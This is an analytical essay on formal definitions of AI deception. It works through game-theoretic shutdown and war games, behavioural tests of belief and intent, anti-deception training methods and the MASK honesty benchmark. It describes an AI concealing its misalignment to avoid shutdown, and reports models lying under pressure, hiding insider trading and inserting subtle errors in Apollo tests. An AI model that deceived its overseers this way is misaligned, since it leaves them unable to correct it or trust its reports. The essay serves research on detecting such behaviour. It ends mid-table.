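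3. *S* has an incentive to *deceive T about V* if *S* has an incentive to signal *V* to *T*, and *T* decides differently from how *T* would if *T* observed *V* and the other players kept the same policies.

In the shutdown game, acting openly is not a best response for the AI, because doing so earns it 1 instead of 10. If the AI acted openly, the human would shut it down half the time, whereas at the equilibrium she never does. The AI therefore has an incentive to influence her decision.

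To check for a signalling incentive, add an arrow from *V* to the human's decision so that she can see the AI's type. She now leaves aligned AIs on and shuts down unaligned ones, whatever they do. Nothing the AI does can change her decision, so it no longer has an incentive to influence her. Its influence in the original game must have come from what its behaviour told her, or failed to tell her, about its type. (In working through this example, the paper twice writes "aligned" for "unaligned" or the reverse, but its formulas are correct.)

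The check for a deception incentive is to compare the human's decisions in the two games while the AI keeps its policy of always helping. She leaves every AI on in the original game but shuts down the unaligned half if she can see each AI's type. The AI therefore has an incentive to deceive her.

This method doesn't require saying what the human believes. Skyrms also compared a receiver with a fully informed one, but by their payoffs rather than their actions. Under this definition, nobody can have an incentive to deceive the human about something she already observes, because adding the arrow would change nothing.

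### Truthful policies

A policy *truthfully signals V* if, however the other players best respond to it, *T* acts as though *T* had observed *V*. The open policy in the shutdown game is truthful in this sense, even if it involves no statements.

Ward and colleagues prove that in a two-player game, if *S* has an incentive to signal *V*, then *S* has an incentive to deceive *T* about *V* if and only if *S*'s policy is not truthful. One direction follows almost directly from the definitions. For the other, suppose the human, *T*, already acts at the equilibrium as she would if she could see the truth. She then earns as much as a fully informed human could against the same AI, *S*. Any other best response to that AI would earn her the same amount, so it would also be a best response for a fully informed human. The AI's policy is therefore truthful whichever best response she picks.

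The argument fails with three or more players. A policy might convey the truth at one equilibrium but not if a third player chose a different best response. Such a policy isn't truthful, yet *S* has no incentive to deceive at the equilibrium where the policy conveys the truth.

According to a second theorem, a truthful policy is best for the human if the AI can affect her payoff only by affecting her decision. In the shutdown game, truthfulness earns her 1 instead of 0. But the proof establishes less than that, because it only compares the human with a better-informed version of herself facing the same AI policy. If she were ignorant of two things, an AI that told her about the more important one could serve her better than an AI that was truthful only about the other.

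### A diamond and a missile report

Ward and colleagues adapt another example from Paul Christiano. A diamond is either in a vault or not, with equal probability. An AI knows which, and a human has to guess. The AI can state plainly whether the diamond is there, or give an accurate prediction in coordinates too precise for a human to understand. Its reward is 1 for the accurate prediction and 0 for the plain statement.

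The AI always gives the coordinates, and the human guesses blindly. If the AI had made the plain statement, which is not a best response, the human would have guessed correctly. If she could see into the vault, the AI's actions would not affect her guess. The AI therefore has an incentive to deceive her, which Ward and colleagues describe as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions.

Kenton and colleagues' 2021 definition would not count the AI's behaviour in this example as deceptive, because the AI's reward doesn't depend on the human's guess and so her response cannot benefit it. Ward and colleagues' influence incentive requires that changing to some worse policy would change the human's decision, but it doesn't require the AI to gain from that decision. The shutdown game does meet the 2021 benefit condition, because the AI earns more when the human leaves it on, but Ward and colleagues'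 definition would apply even if the AI gained nothing from her decision.

In the other example, an AI deceives someone about information it doesn't have. An intelligence report predicts either that a nuclear attack is coming, with probability *p*, or that it isn't. An AI that has not seen the report can pass it to a human commander or withhold it. The commander wants to launch a strike only if an attack is coming. The AI's payoff is 1 if she doesn't launch and −1 if she does.

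Suppose *p* is 0.3. Without the report, the commander assumes that no attack is coming and doesn't launch, so the AI gets 1. With the report, she launches 30% of the time and the AI averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. It therefore withholds the report and has an incentive to deceive her. If *p* is 0.7, she would launch without the report, so passing it on raises the AI's average from −1 to −0.4. The AI then has an incentive to signal but not to deceive. Its preferences are the same in both cases, and only the commander's prior expectation has changed.

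### Choosing an equilibrium

The definitions apply to one equilibrium at a time, and different equilibria of the same game can give different results. Suppose an attack is unlikely and the commander's policy is to launch if the report fails to arrive. The AI would get −1 for withholding the report and 0.4 for passing it on, so it passes it on. The commander's policy doesn't lower her payoff, because she never has to carry out the threat. Each policy is a best response to the other, so this is an equilibrium, and the AI has no incentive to deceive her. It is an exception to Ward and colleagues' claim that the AI withholds the report at every equilibrium when an attack is unlikely.

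The commander's threat isn't credible, because launching would be a mistake if the report did go missing. Game theorists use *equilibrium refinements* to exclude such threats, and *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) adapted two of them for influence diagrams. Ward and colleagues planned to use refinements in later work.

A stricter test is whether the incentive exists at every equilibrium. The later framework in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) can be used to ask this. In the shutdown game, the incentive does exist at every equilibrium. The AI has an incentive to deceive the human even in a perverse equilibrium where it never helps and she would shut it down if it helped.

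### Choosing a graph

The result can also change if the modeller draws the graph differently. If the modeller removes the arrow from *V* to the AI's decision in the shutdown game, the AI doesn't know whether it is aligned. The AI can still always help and the human can still always leave it on, exactly as before. But the human could not learn anything about the AI's type from any policy it chose, so the AI has no incentive to signal or deceive.

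This seems right, since the AI has nothing to hide. But the modeller must then decide whether the AI knows its own type. For a real language model, that is close to the kind of question about internal states that functional definitions were meant to avoid.

The definition runs into a further difficulty when an AI can influence a person in more than one way. Suppose the AI in the shutdown game could also pay the human 3 to leave it on, which would cost it 5. It doesn't need to pay while she can't see its type, because always helping is enough to keep it on and reduces its payoff by less. If she could see its type, however, an unaligned AI would pay her, and she would accept, since leaving it on would give her −1 + 3 = 2 instead of the 1 she gets for shutting it down. The AI would then have an incentive to influence her even when she observed *V*, so it fails the condition for a signalling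 incentive. Under the definition, it therefore has no incentive to deceive her when she can't see its type, even though it still hides its type from her.

Ward and colleagues recognise that they cannot separate signalling from other influence in such cases without explicitly modelling beliefs. This matters in the example, where an option that the AI never uses is enough to remove the deception incentive.

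### People who do not know the AI's policy

At a Nash equilibrium, each player responds as well as possible to what the others are actually doing, so the human in the shutdown game has not been fooled in the ordinary sense. She acts as if she knew that half of all helpful AIs are unaligned, but she can't tell which ones.

AI systems mislead many people who are not in this position. The support agent from earlier tells every customer "no refund is possible". If four in five customers who ask are owed a refund, a customer who knew the agent's policy would ignore the message and insist. The agent's choice of words would then not affect its reward, so all its policies would be best responses. An influence incentive requires, by definition, a policy that isn't a best response, so the agent would have no incentive to influence her, and therefore none to deceive her.

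In the original example, however, customers gave up because they did not know that the agent said this to everyone. Kenton and colleagues' definition covers these customers because it depends on how people respond, whether or not their response is the best one available. A game would cover them only if it included customers who trust the agent more than they should.

The AI may not play the equilibrium either. It has an incentive to deceive if its best response is deceptive, but training may not find that policy. An AI that learned to act openly in the shutdown game might never try helping when it is unaligned.

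### A very wide notion of deception

Suppose a hospital's AI earns reward for keeping medical records private. An insurer would set a different premium if it saw a patient's record. The AI could change the premium by disclosing the record, but disclosure would not be a best response. If the insurer could already see the record, the AI would have no influence over the premium. By this definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive the insurer, but most people would say it is keeping the patient's information confidential.

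Ward and colleagues see the generality of their definition as both a strength and a weakness. Proving that a system has no incentive to deceive in this broad sense would give more assurance than proving that it has no incentive to lie. The shutdown game with a payment option weakens this argument, because the AI in that game conceals its type yet has no incentive to deceive under the definition.

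They also suggest ways of narrowing the definition, such as basing it on honesty, as Evans and colleagues define it, instead of truthfulness. The AI with the unread intelligence report would then no longer count as deceptive, because it has no belief about what the report says. But this would offer less assurance, since a system could avoid counting as deceptive by manipulating its own beliefs. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) uses a narrower definition than the 2022 one. Under this newer definition, deception works by "introducing false epistemic inputs", which would exclude the hospital's AI because it tells the insurer nothing false.

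Ward and colleagues also thought that the instrumental control incentive might separate intentional from unintentional deception. In the shutdown game, a path runs from the AI's action through the human's decision to the AI's own utility, so the AI gains by influencing her. The diamond example has no such path, and the human's confusion is only a side effect. In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (2023), they made intention a requirement for deception.

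## Intention and belief inferred from behaviour

For their 2023 definition of deception, Ward and colleagues went back to Carson's, which requires the deceiver to intend the false belief. They still wanted to judge a system only by what it does, so they defined belief and intention by behaviour. In their version, a signaller *S* deceives a target *T* about a proposition *φ* if:

1. *S* intends to bring about *T*'s decision;
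2. *T* believes *φ*, and *φ* is false; and
3. *S* does not believe *φ*.

They apply the definition to *structural causal games*. These are influence diagrams for several agents, and they can also be used to work out what would have happened if an agent had known more or if some event had been certain from the start.

### The war game

One army, the signaller, is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows whether it is strong, but its enemy, the target, does not. The signaller either defends its position or retreats. The target sees that choice and decides whether to attack.

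The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. In one Nash equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only an army that retreats. The payoffs below compare this signaller's policy with an honest one, assuming that the target attacks only armies that retreat.

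| Signaller's policy | Strong signaller | Weak signaller | Signaller's average | Target's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Defend only if strong | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |

A weak army therefore gains 1 by defending, and the target loses 0.1 on average compared with knowing the truth.

Under the 2023 definition, an agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. At the equilibrium, the target never attacks. It would not attack if it knew the army was strong either, but it would if it knew the army was weak. It therefore believes the army is strong, and this belief is false one time in ten.

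An agent *intends* to influence something if that influence was the reason for its decision, so that it would have decided differently if the effect had already been achieved. For example, a weak army defends when it could have retreated. If the target were certain not to attack, the army would get 3 by retreating and only 2 by defending, so it would retreat. It must therefore have defended to prevent the attack.

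The third condition also holds. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so its decision does not depend on its strength, and it fails the test for believing that it is strong. A weak signaller therefore deceives the target. By the same test, a weak signaller doesn't believe that it is weak either, although it can see that it is. This doesn't change the result, because Carson's definition requires only that the deceiver not believe the falsehood.

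### Acting as if certain

Philosophers distinguish believing something from *accepting* it, which roughly means acting as though one knew it. Ward and colleagues treat the two as the same, arguing that acceptance is what matters when agents have reasons to influence each other's behaviour. So the customer who suspects that "no refund is possible" is false but gives up anyway counts as believing it.

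Inferring belief from behaviour can go wrong because people often act on possibilities they think unlikely. A woman who buys fire insurance would do so if she knew her house was going to burn down this year, and wouldn't if she knew it was not. If buying insurance is the only decision in the model, she counts as believing that her house will burn down.

Suppose an honest salesman tells her accurately that fires are rare but ruinous, and she buys the policy. He intends her to buy it, since he wouldn't have talked to her if she had been certain to buy it anyway. Her house doesn't burn down, so her "belief" that it will is false. He doesn't believe that it will, since he would have sold her the policy whether or not the house was going to burn. All three conditions hold, so by the definition he has deceived her, even though he said nothing untrue or misleading.

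Ward and colleagues acknowledge that an all-or-nothing notion of belief may measure deception less precisely than a continuous one. In the insurance case, it also misclassifies an honest sale as deception. A definition using degrees of belief could compare how likely the woman thought a fire was before and after talking to the salesman, but a single yes-or-no decision would no longer be enough to infer her belief.

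### Reasons for acting

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) introduced the idea that an effect is intended if the agent would have had no reason to act had that effect been guaranteed anyway. In one of its examples, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Louis wouldn't have planted the bomb if it had made no difference to whether Rufus died, but he would have planted it even if it had made no difference to whether Sibella died. So he intended to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

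This simple test fails when someone has two sufficient reasons. Suppose Louis gains 50 from each death, and ignore the risk of prison. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and the reverse is also true, so the test implies that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that together provide the reason. Write *a* for what the agent did, *R* for a set of alternatives, and *O* for a set of outcomes. The agent intends to affect everything in *O* if *O* is a smallest set for which

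$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] \;\le\; \max_{a' \in R}\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a',\ O \text{ fixed as it would be under } a].$$

The left side is 100 because two people die. Not planting the bomb is worth 50 if only Rufus's death is guaranteed, but 100 if both deaths are. Only the second value satisfies the condition, so Louis intended both deaths.

The answer depends on which alternatives go into *R*. In another example, a man chooses a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend over one that pays the same and pleases his parents. He values the money at 5, impressing his girlfriend at 3, pleasing his parents at 2 and working at −1, so his choice is worth 7. Suppose the alternative is having no job, which is worth 0. If he were guaranteed only the money or only his girlfriend's admiration, having no job would still be worse than his choice. If he were guaranteed both, it would be at least as good,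 so he intended both. If the alternative is the other job, he intended only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have been paid either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right comparison. In the war game the natural alternative is the honest policy, but it is less obvious what a chatbot should have said instead.

Intending to influence something is also different from intending a particular result. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. To account for this difference, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intends the best result it thinks possible. Ward and colleagues adopted the same rule in 2023.

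*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows a fault in this rule, using the example of a recommendation algorithm that earns reward for watch-time and shows people addictive videos. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the algorithm, although it can't make anyone fall asleep. The older rule counts watching as intended only when the user falls asleep, which is the wrong way round. The 2024 definition fixes particular outcomes in particular circumstances, and counts an outcome as intended only if the agent thinks its own decision causes it.

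### Intent in criminal law

Lawyers have been judging people's intent for much longer than computer scientists have, and *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) builds on their practice. An English trial judge once told jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent, and had to judge it from what he did and said. Ashton points out that one can look inside an algorithm, though many learning algorithms never explicitly predict the results of their actions and so may contain no forecast to examine.

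Ashton holds that an agent directly intends a result if it had a choice, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. The result need not be likely, so an assassin who tries a very long shot and hits has still intended to kill. The aim can be implicit, when the agent had an alternative it thought less likely to produce the result. Ashton defends this as reflecting what courts do, but taken literally it seems to make most foreseen side effects directly intended.

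The law has a separate category, oblique intent, for foreseen side effects. Someone who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die, has obliquely intended their deaths, and English courts can treat that as murder. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, the bomber did not intend the deaths, because he would have gone ahead even if the passengers had been certain to survive. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds oblique intent to tests of this kind.

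The choice matters for the AI that reports a diamond's location in unreadable coordinates. Under the 2023 definition of intention, it does not intend to influence the human's guess, so it does not deceive her. But if it foresaw that its report would almost certainly leave her guessing, a lawyer might say that it obliquely intended this. The hospital's AI does not deceive the insurer under the 2023 definition either, because it would keep patients' records private whatever premium the insurer charged.

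### A noisy channel and a mistaken umpire

Ward and colleagues use two further examples to show what the conditions about the signaller exclude. In the first, one submarine sends another the correct location of a minefield, but noise corrupts the message. The second submarine ends up with a false belief that the first doesn't share, so the second and third conditions hold. The first submarine also intended to influence where the other went, but presumably it was trying to steer it away from the mines. It didn't intend the decision that the noise produced, so the first condition fails.

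In the second example, a tennis umpire sees correctly 99% of the time whether a ball is in. This time he wrongly thinks it is in, and says so. He intends the player to act on his call, and the player now has a false belief, so the first two conditions hold. But he would have called the ball out if he had known it was out, so by the behavioural test he believes his own call and has not deceived anyone.

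Inferring belief from behaviour can identify a single honest mistake, which Kenton and colleagues' benefit condition cannot do. Suppose the support agent denies a refund based on an out-of-date database. Correcting the database directly tests whether the agent believed what it wrote. If it would then offer the refund, it believed the denial and made an honest mistake, even though it earned its reward. If it would still deny the refund, it did not believe what it wrote.

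### Training agents not to deceive

A definition that a computer can check might also be useful during training. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, June 2023) compared two ways of using one.

The first was to train with *path-specific objectives*, a method from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022). The designer marks some part of the world as delicate, and the agent learns as though its actions had no effect on its reward through that part. For instance, a system that recommends posts could learn in a model where users' opinions develop as they would without it. It might still change people's opinions, but it would not have learned to do so to get clicks. In the experiments, the delicate part was the target's decision.

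The second method was a *shield*. The signaller starts with a policy known to be safe. Whenever training finds a better policy, a program checks every possible situation to see whether the signaller would deceive the target. It blocks the new policy if it finds any deception and adopts it otherwise.

Both methods worked in the war game, where a signaller trained without either learned to always defend. With path-specific objectives, the signaller was rewarded in training only for doing what suited its type, not for deterring an attack, so it learned to retreat when weak.

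In the other game, the target bets on a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. Only the signaller sees the number, and it can name any of the three. The signaller usually earns reward when the target bets correctly, but one time in ten it would earn more if the target bet on the next number up (or on 0, if the number is 2). It earns the most by telling the truth except on those occasions. The target still does better by following the signaller's advice, which is right 90% of the time, than by guessing, which is right one time in three.

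The shield blocked this policy, and the signaller learned to tell the truth every time. Path-specific objectives failed because the signaller could earn reward only through the target's bets. Once training ignored the signaller's influence on those bets, all policies were equally good and it learned nothing. The method had removed the reward for helping the target along with the reward for misleading it. Sahbane and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way will also not learn to teach, persuade or coordinate with people. This would be a serious drawback for a chatbot, which does most of its good by influencing the person it talks to.

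The shield's success is a modest result. Each game had a single move and a target whose policy never changed, and Sahbane and colleagues say the best policies were easy to work out without training. Checking every situation may be impossible in a larger problem. The method also needs a safe policy to start from, and someone must specify the proposition that the signaller might deceive the target about. Specifying it is simple when the only hidden fact is a number from 0 to 2, but harder for a chatbot, which could mislead its users about almost anything.

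### Testing a language model's intentions

The behavioural test of intention gives clear results for some trained agents. In the video game CoinRun, one agent was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end. Ward and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper that getting the coin had therefore not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer ran to the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. The test is one way to find out whether the goal an agent has learned (its mesa-objective) matches the goal it was trained on (the base objective).

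They also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They told it to make a user say "banana" once, and when the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It still hinted if the user's question mentioned an apple, but if the question already mentioned a banana, it just agreed that this was a good choice. This suggests that it intended the user to say "banana" and not just to name a fruit.

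Another case was harder to interpret. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the researchers added "I already know how to make C-4" to the request, it refused. On a naive reading, GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make a bomb, since it refused once the user said they already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful.

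The difficulty is probably general. In a game on paper, the modeller can fix an event and leave everything else alone. With a language model, the researcher has to describe the event in the prompt, which may also change how the model interprets the situation or which of its trained habits apply.

In their 2024 paper, Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test matches a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and goals, but only under strong assumptions. The agent must respond optimally to every change in its circumstances, and must depart from the alternative policy only when it gains from doing so. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to meeting these assumptions for the test to be useful, but admit that it is unclear how far language models meet them.

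Ward and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions. Suppose the shop tells its support agent that a ticket will close by itself tonight, whatever the agent writes. If the agent now offers the refund, it probably used to refuse in order to close the ticket. If it still refuses, it may have had some other aim, or it may not have understood what the shop told it. It may also refuse simply because it did so often in training.

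### Comparing what models say with what they believe

Testing whether a model contradicts its own beliefs is easier. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes MASK, the honesty test that Hu and colleagues used on their fine-tuned models. The researchers wrote 1,500 examples, each about a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Each example has a *pressure prompt*, which might ask the model to draft a press statement in which a false claim would be convenient. The researchers also ask the model about the fact in neutral terms three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.

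The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts this belief, but not if it avoids the question or has no consistent belief. Another language model extracts the answers, and its verdicts matched human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150. The benchmark doesn't cover silence or statements that are true but misleading.

Ren and colleagues tested the leading models of early 2025 and many smaller ones. The last two columns give the percentage of examples on which a model lied at least once in ten attempts and the percentage on which its belief was true.

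| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Lied at least once in ten | Belief true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 44.9 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 35.8 | 23.0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was honest most often, but in fewer than half of the examples. The table shows how models behaved in early 2025, and developers have since replaced all the leading models in it. Researchers were still using the benchmark in December of that year, when *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reported an attempt to make models more honest by adjusting their internal activations.

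The benchmark's headline honesty score is 100 minus the percentage of lies. The smallest Llama scored highest of any model because, in nearly three-quarters of the examples, it either evaded the question or had no stable belief to contradict, and neither counts as a lie.

This also affects a more general finding, that models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but lower honesty scores. When Ren and colleagues excluded examples on which a model had no belief, the link between computing power and lying weakened. When they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts, the link disappeared. Larger models were clearly not more honest, but the evidence that they were less honest is fairly weak.

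A model's neutral answer might not be its real belief, since it could be playing one role when it answers a plain question and another when it writes a press statement. Ren and colleagues therefore took GPT-4o out of its role after its replies and asked whether what it had said was true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time, which is some evidence that GPT-4o could recognise its false statements as false. But the follow-up is another neutral question about the same fact, so one would expect it to get much the same answer as the earlier neutral questions.

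Ren and colleagues define lying as including an intention that someone believe the statement, but they don't test for this intention. They chose situations in which the false text would plausibly mislead somebody, and assumed the intention was there. A researcher could check for it with a test like Ward and colleagues', by telling the model that the readers of the press statement already believe the false claim and seeing whether it still makes the claim. If it does, it probably didn't make the claim to persuade them. It may have written the falsehood just because the user's request called for it.

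## Objections to defining deception without intent

Kenton and colleagues wanted a definition of deception that would not depend on testing a system for intent. Their case for leaving intent out comes down to three premises:

1. It is difficult to tell whether an AI system intends anything, and this may remain true of future systems.
2. People who need to find deceptive behaviour shouldn't have to wait until someone solves that problem.
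3. A system's behaviour and its objective are together enough to identify systematic misleading.

This is a practical argument, and it would hold even if AI systems had intentions, as long as nobody could reliably detect those intentions.

### Whether anyone can detect intent

The claim that intent is hard to detect was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now, because Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention has since produced clear results for the agents trained on CoinRun.

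However, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) note in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that if an agent acts the same way whether a proposition is true or false, nobody can identify its belief about that proposition from its behaviour. For example, if the support agent tells every customer "no refund is possible", its behaviour doesn't show whether it has worked out which customers are owed a refund or has never learned to look this up.

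Researchers can also look for intent in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which a model managing a simulated share portfolio received an insider tip. Before reporting to its manager, the model sometimes wrote things like "I can't admit to acting on insider information". The paper also describes experiments in which hints added to test questions often changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning acknowledged the hints only 20–30% of the time. A stated plan to mislead is therefore some evidence of intent, but the lack of one is poor evidence that there was no intent.

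People can sometimes ascribe intent to an AI system, but not reliably enough to build every definition on it. This gives only limited support to Kenton and colleagues' definition, which leaves intent out, because they allow benefit to be measured by a mesa-objective inferred from how the system behaves outside training. Inferring what a system pursues from its behavior is most of what is needed to infer its intent. Their definition avoids that inference only when benefit is measured by the base objective.

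### Accidents that pay

A definition that doesn't require evidence of intent may cover too much. Reinforcement-learning systems explore by sometimes trying a random action to find out what reward it brings. Suppose the support agent, early in training, randomly sends "no refund is possible" to a customer who is owed a refund. She gives up and her ticket closes. Every condition of the 2021 definition holds, although the agent has not yet learned what effect the message has.

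Carroll and colleagues use such a case to argue against leaving intent out of a definition of manipulation. A definition that required the behaviour to be covert, harmful and favoured by the system's objective would still cover a system that behaved this way once while exploring. They think that would be an accident. Chance errors raise the same difficulty. If the agent garbles a reply and says that refunds take 90 days instead of 9, and the customer decides not to request one, it has again deceived her under the 2021 definition.

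Kenton and colleagues could reply that they were interested in systematic behaviour, and add a condition to make this explicit: the benefit must explain why the system learned to behave as it does. Suppose that each round of training multiplies the odds of the false message by $e^{0.3}$, because it closes 70% of tickets and the truth closes 40%. If the agent starts by sending the false message one time in a hundred, the odds after *t* rounds are

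$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{1}{99}\,e^{0.3t},$$

where *x* is the proportion of replies that contain it. After 20 rounds, *x* is about 80%. Had the false message closed no more tickets than the truth, *x* would still be 1%. The extra reward therefore explains almost all of the false messages at that stage and none of them at the start. After five rounds *x* is about 4%, and roughly a quarter of those messages would have occurred anyway, so there is no sharp point at which the accidents turn into deception.

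With this condition, the 2021 definition comes close to Artiga and Paternotte's, under which a deceptive thing has the function of misinforming. It also becomes harder to apply, because the shop would have to retrain its agent without the extra reward. Retraining would be expensive for a large model, and impossible for someone who only uses a model another company trained.

The 2025 survey *AI Deception* suggests three signs of deception that an observer could look for in a finished system: a false statement is more likely when it benefits the system more, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what people believe and do. A made-up reference that happens to impress a reader and earn a good rating would not normally show this pattern.

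An honest mistake could still show all three signs. Suppose the shop's database wrongly lists no refunds for its oldest products, and the customers who own them happen to give up most easily. The agent's denials would be most common where they were most profitable, would recur consistently, and would change what customers did. The shop could discover that the database was the cause only by correcting it.

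Carroll and colleagues also imagine an untrained system with random settings that could, with extremely low probability, manipulate people as effectively as any other system. They conclude that manipulation doesn't require an incentive. The added condition would exclude this system because it has learned nothing. That is a fault if the definition is meant to identify harm to people, since the system's victims would be just as badly off, but not if it is meant to help designers correct a system's reward, since this system has none.

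More seriously, the added condition excludes some lies that a safety team would badly want to catch. In a situation unlike any in its training, a capable system might work out that a lie would serve its purpose, and tell it once. Starace and colleagues cite tests by Alexander Meinke and others at Apollo Research, in which five leading models of 2024 deceived people strategically, for instance by introducing subtle errors into their work. According to Starace and colleagues, nobody had trained these models to deceive and no reward had encouraged it. Outsiders can't easily check the claim about rewards, but if it is right, past benefit does not explain the behaviour. A test of intention is better suited to a lie that a system plans for the first time than a test based on past reward, which is better suited to habits.

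### Benefit after training

A deployed model usually receives no reward, so it is unclear what "benefits the agent" means. This doesn't matter if the benefit only has to explain how the system learned its behaviour. The support agent denies refunds today because denials earned reward during training, even if they no longer do.

That answer doesn't cover goals that a system acquires after training. In one of Meinke's tests, the researchers told a model to make public transport more efficient and added, "Nothing else matters." Summerfield and colleagues point out that many experiments of this kind give the model a goal in its instructions and then reveal information that conflicts with that goal. A lie that served such a goal would earn the model no reward. The goal isn't obviously a mesa-objective either, since it came from the instructions and would disappear with them.

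Outsiders don't know enough about a model's training to work out whether a particular lie would have raised its reward overall. Developers reward models for following instructions, so one could argue that lying to serve an instructed goal is the sort of behaviour that was rewarded in training, but developers also try to penalise dishonesty.

The 2025 survey accepts any gain to the system, whether short-term or long-term, direct or indirect, including continued use and good evaluations. This solves the problem of deployed models by making the condition very easy to meet, since almost any falsehood that people like could lead them to keep using a system. The condition then does little to separate deception from error, which was its purpose.

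### The same replies from different causes

Two systems can also behave alike for reasons that matter later. Suppose a shop has three support agents that all tell customers "no refund is possible". One does so out of habit, because denials earned reward. Another repeats an out-of-date manual. The third predicts which message will close each ticket and sends that one. Their logs look the same until the shop changes something:

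| What the shop does | Habitual agent | Agent with the old manual | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the manual | Still denies refunds | Offers refunds | Still denies refunds |
| Announces that it will block false replies | Still denies refunds | Still denies refunds | Quotes a true rule that misleads |

The habitual agent and the planning agent are equally deceptive under the 2021 definition, but they need different remedies. Penalizing every falsehood the shop detects might cure the habit, but the planning agent might respond by misleading customers in ways the shop doesn't check. This is awkward for Kenton and colleagues, who distinguished deception from error because they expected the distinction to indicate the remedy.

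Such differences have also appeared in real systems. Carroll and colleagues cite experiments in which language models and game-playing agents pursued different goals in new situations, even after training to perfect accuracy in familiar ones.

A defender of the 2021 definition can answer that it identifies behaviour worth investigating and was never meant to predict what a system will do next. The shop can also tell the three agents apart without mentioning intent, by changing their circumstances and observing the results. This is a good answer, but it means accepting that ordinary behaviour and a training objective aren't always enough to tell agents apart. The shop would need much the same experiments that Ward and colleagues use to infer intention. The two sides would still disagree about how many of these experiments someone should run before calling a system deceptive.

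### Two later definitions

Other researchers have tried to keep the functional approach while excluding accidents. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in another survey called *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing others to hold false beliefs "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth". "Pursuit" means only that the pattern of false beliefs helps bring about some outcome connected with the system's training or functioning, so the definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals.

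Requiring a systematic pattern excludes the exploring agent and the garbled reply. The definition is otherwise very broad, because Park and colleagues count imitating text as an outcome other than the truth. Their examples of deception include language models that repeat the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Kenton and colleagues would call that an error, since a pure text predictor gains nothing when people believe the myth.

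Park and colleagues also cite a finding by Ethan Perez and others that language models give more of these wrong answers when the user seems less educated. That looks more like deception, because the falsehoods go to the people who may be most likely to accept them. But imitation could also explain it, if questions written in a less educated style tend to get worse answers on the web.

The 2025 survey starts from the functional tradition and describes deception "regardless of mental-state analogues". It calls a signal deceptive if:

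1. the receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain;
2. the action is rational given what the receiver believes after the signal; and
3. the receiver's belief conflicts with the signaller's belief, whether or not the receiver's belief is false.

The last condition refers to something very like a mental state. It usefully excludes honest mistakes, such as a denial based on an outdated database. But applying it requires finding out what the agent believes, which is one of the difficulties a functional definition was supposed to avoid. The survey could borrow Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of belief, but that test gives no answer in some cases.

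The condition also conflicts with the survey's description of its approach, which is to ask whether signals systematically induce *false* beliefs. Suppose the agent's records list refunds as available, it tells a customer that they aren't, and the shop happens to have abolished them that morning. The customer's belief is true but conflicts with the agent's, so the agent has deceived her under the survey's formal definition.

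The three definitions disagree about several of these cases:

| Case | Kenton and colleagues | Park and colleagues | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
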